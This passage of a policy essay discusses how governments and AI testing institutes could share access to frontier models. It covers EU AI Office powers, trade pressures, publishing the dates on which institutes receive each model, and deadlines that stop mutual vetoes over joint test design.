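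A legal right also doesn't give the AI Office control over what counts as a good test. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. Developers decide what "safe" means, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of such choices, which developers would have to disclose but could still make as they saw fit. The office could go further by designing its own tests under Article 92, but it would need staff as skilled at designing them as the people who built the model.

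If the Commission used its power to remove a leading model from the market, European companies would lose it while their American competitors kept it. The United States also treats European technology rules as a trade issue, so a dispute over one model could easily lead to tariffs. Developers know that the Commission is less likely to carry out a threat that would hurt Europe this much.

Britain could still gain from a similar law, which would at least make a refusal illegal for models on sale there. But the British market is much smaller than the EU's, so a company might find it easier to stay away. For models that aren't on sale yet, Britain would still need the company's agreement, and probably the US government's tolerance.

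### Equal votes without equal power

The strongest objection to all these rules is that the country with the developers can evade them. Ardia's government could sign an agreement on simultaneous access, then telephone a company's chief executive and suggest that technical problems might delay Belmor's copy. The company would have the same reasons to comply as American developers have now, and Belmor would have no model to test, even though it still had equal chairs and a notice period.

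The three older arrangements support this objection, since in each both sides had something to withhold. Some rivers flow from Canada into the United States, so each country is sometimes upstream. Argentina and Brazil could close their plants to each other, and the EU and the United States each make aircraft that the other's airlines want to buy. A weaker partner in AI testing also needs something to withhold. Britain has skilled testers whose work companies value, and the EU has a large market. Smaller countries could pool what they have, for example by agreeing that a model sold in any of them must be open to a shared testing team, but no group of allies has yet done this.

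The objection is less convincing as an argument against having rules. Informal pressure works best when nobody can see it. If developers had to publish the date on which each institute received each model, Belmor could show that its copy arrived 30 days late, and journalists would ask why. In September 2026, the public learned of the request only through unnamed officials. Ardia might still make such a request, but both it and the company would have to expect some embarrassment.

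Rules also help a friendly government restrain itself. An official in Washington who wanted to keep British testers involved could only argue that excluding them would annoy Britain. With a rule in place, the official could have made the stronger argument that excluding them would break an agreement.

Strict equality, on the other hand, can stop the work altogether. Joint referrals to the International Joint Commission require both governments to agree, so pollution could cross the US-Canada border for years before the commission received the case. Equal contributions can be just as limiting. If Britain and Canada had to pay equal shares of a joint programme, and the Canadian institute spent its whole budget of about C$10 million (roughly £5.5 million), the programme could cost no more than about £11 million, even if Britain's institute had six times that amount.

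A mutual veto over test design would be worse. Suppose Ardia wants to test a model's hacking skills on 40 tasks and Belmor insists on 60 different ones. If both must approve the whole list, each can block the other's tasks until its own are accepted, and the model will be on sale before they agree. A cautious developer might even prefer this, because the delay keeps the tests from finding problems with its model.

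Most of the seven rules avoid the problem because they let each side act alone. Belmor's rights to publish and to run its own tests don't stop Ardia from running its own tests or publishing something different. Shared decisions are harder, but a deadline could keep them from blocking everything. If the two institutes didn't agree on a joint list of tasks within a week, each would run its own list on the same model and send the other the results. Their scores would be less comparable, but testing would start on time.
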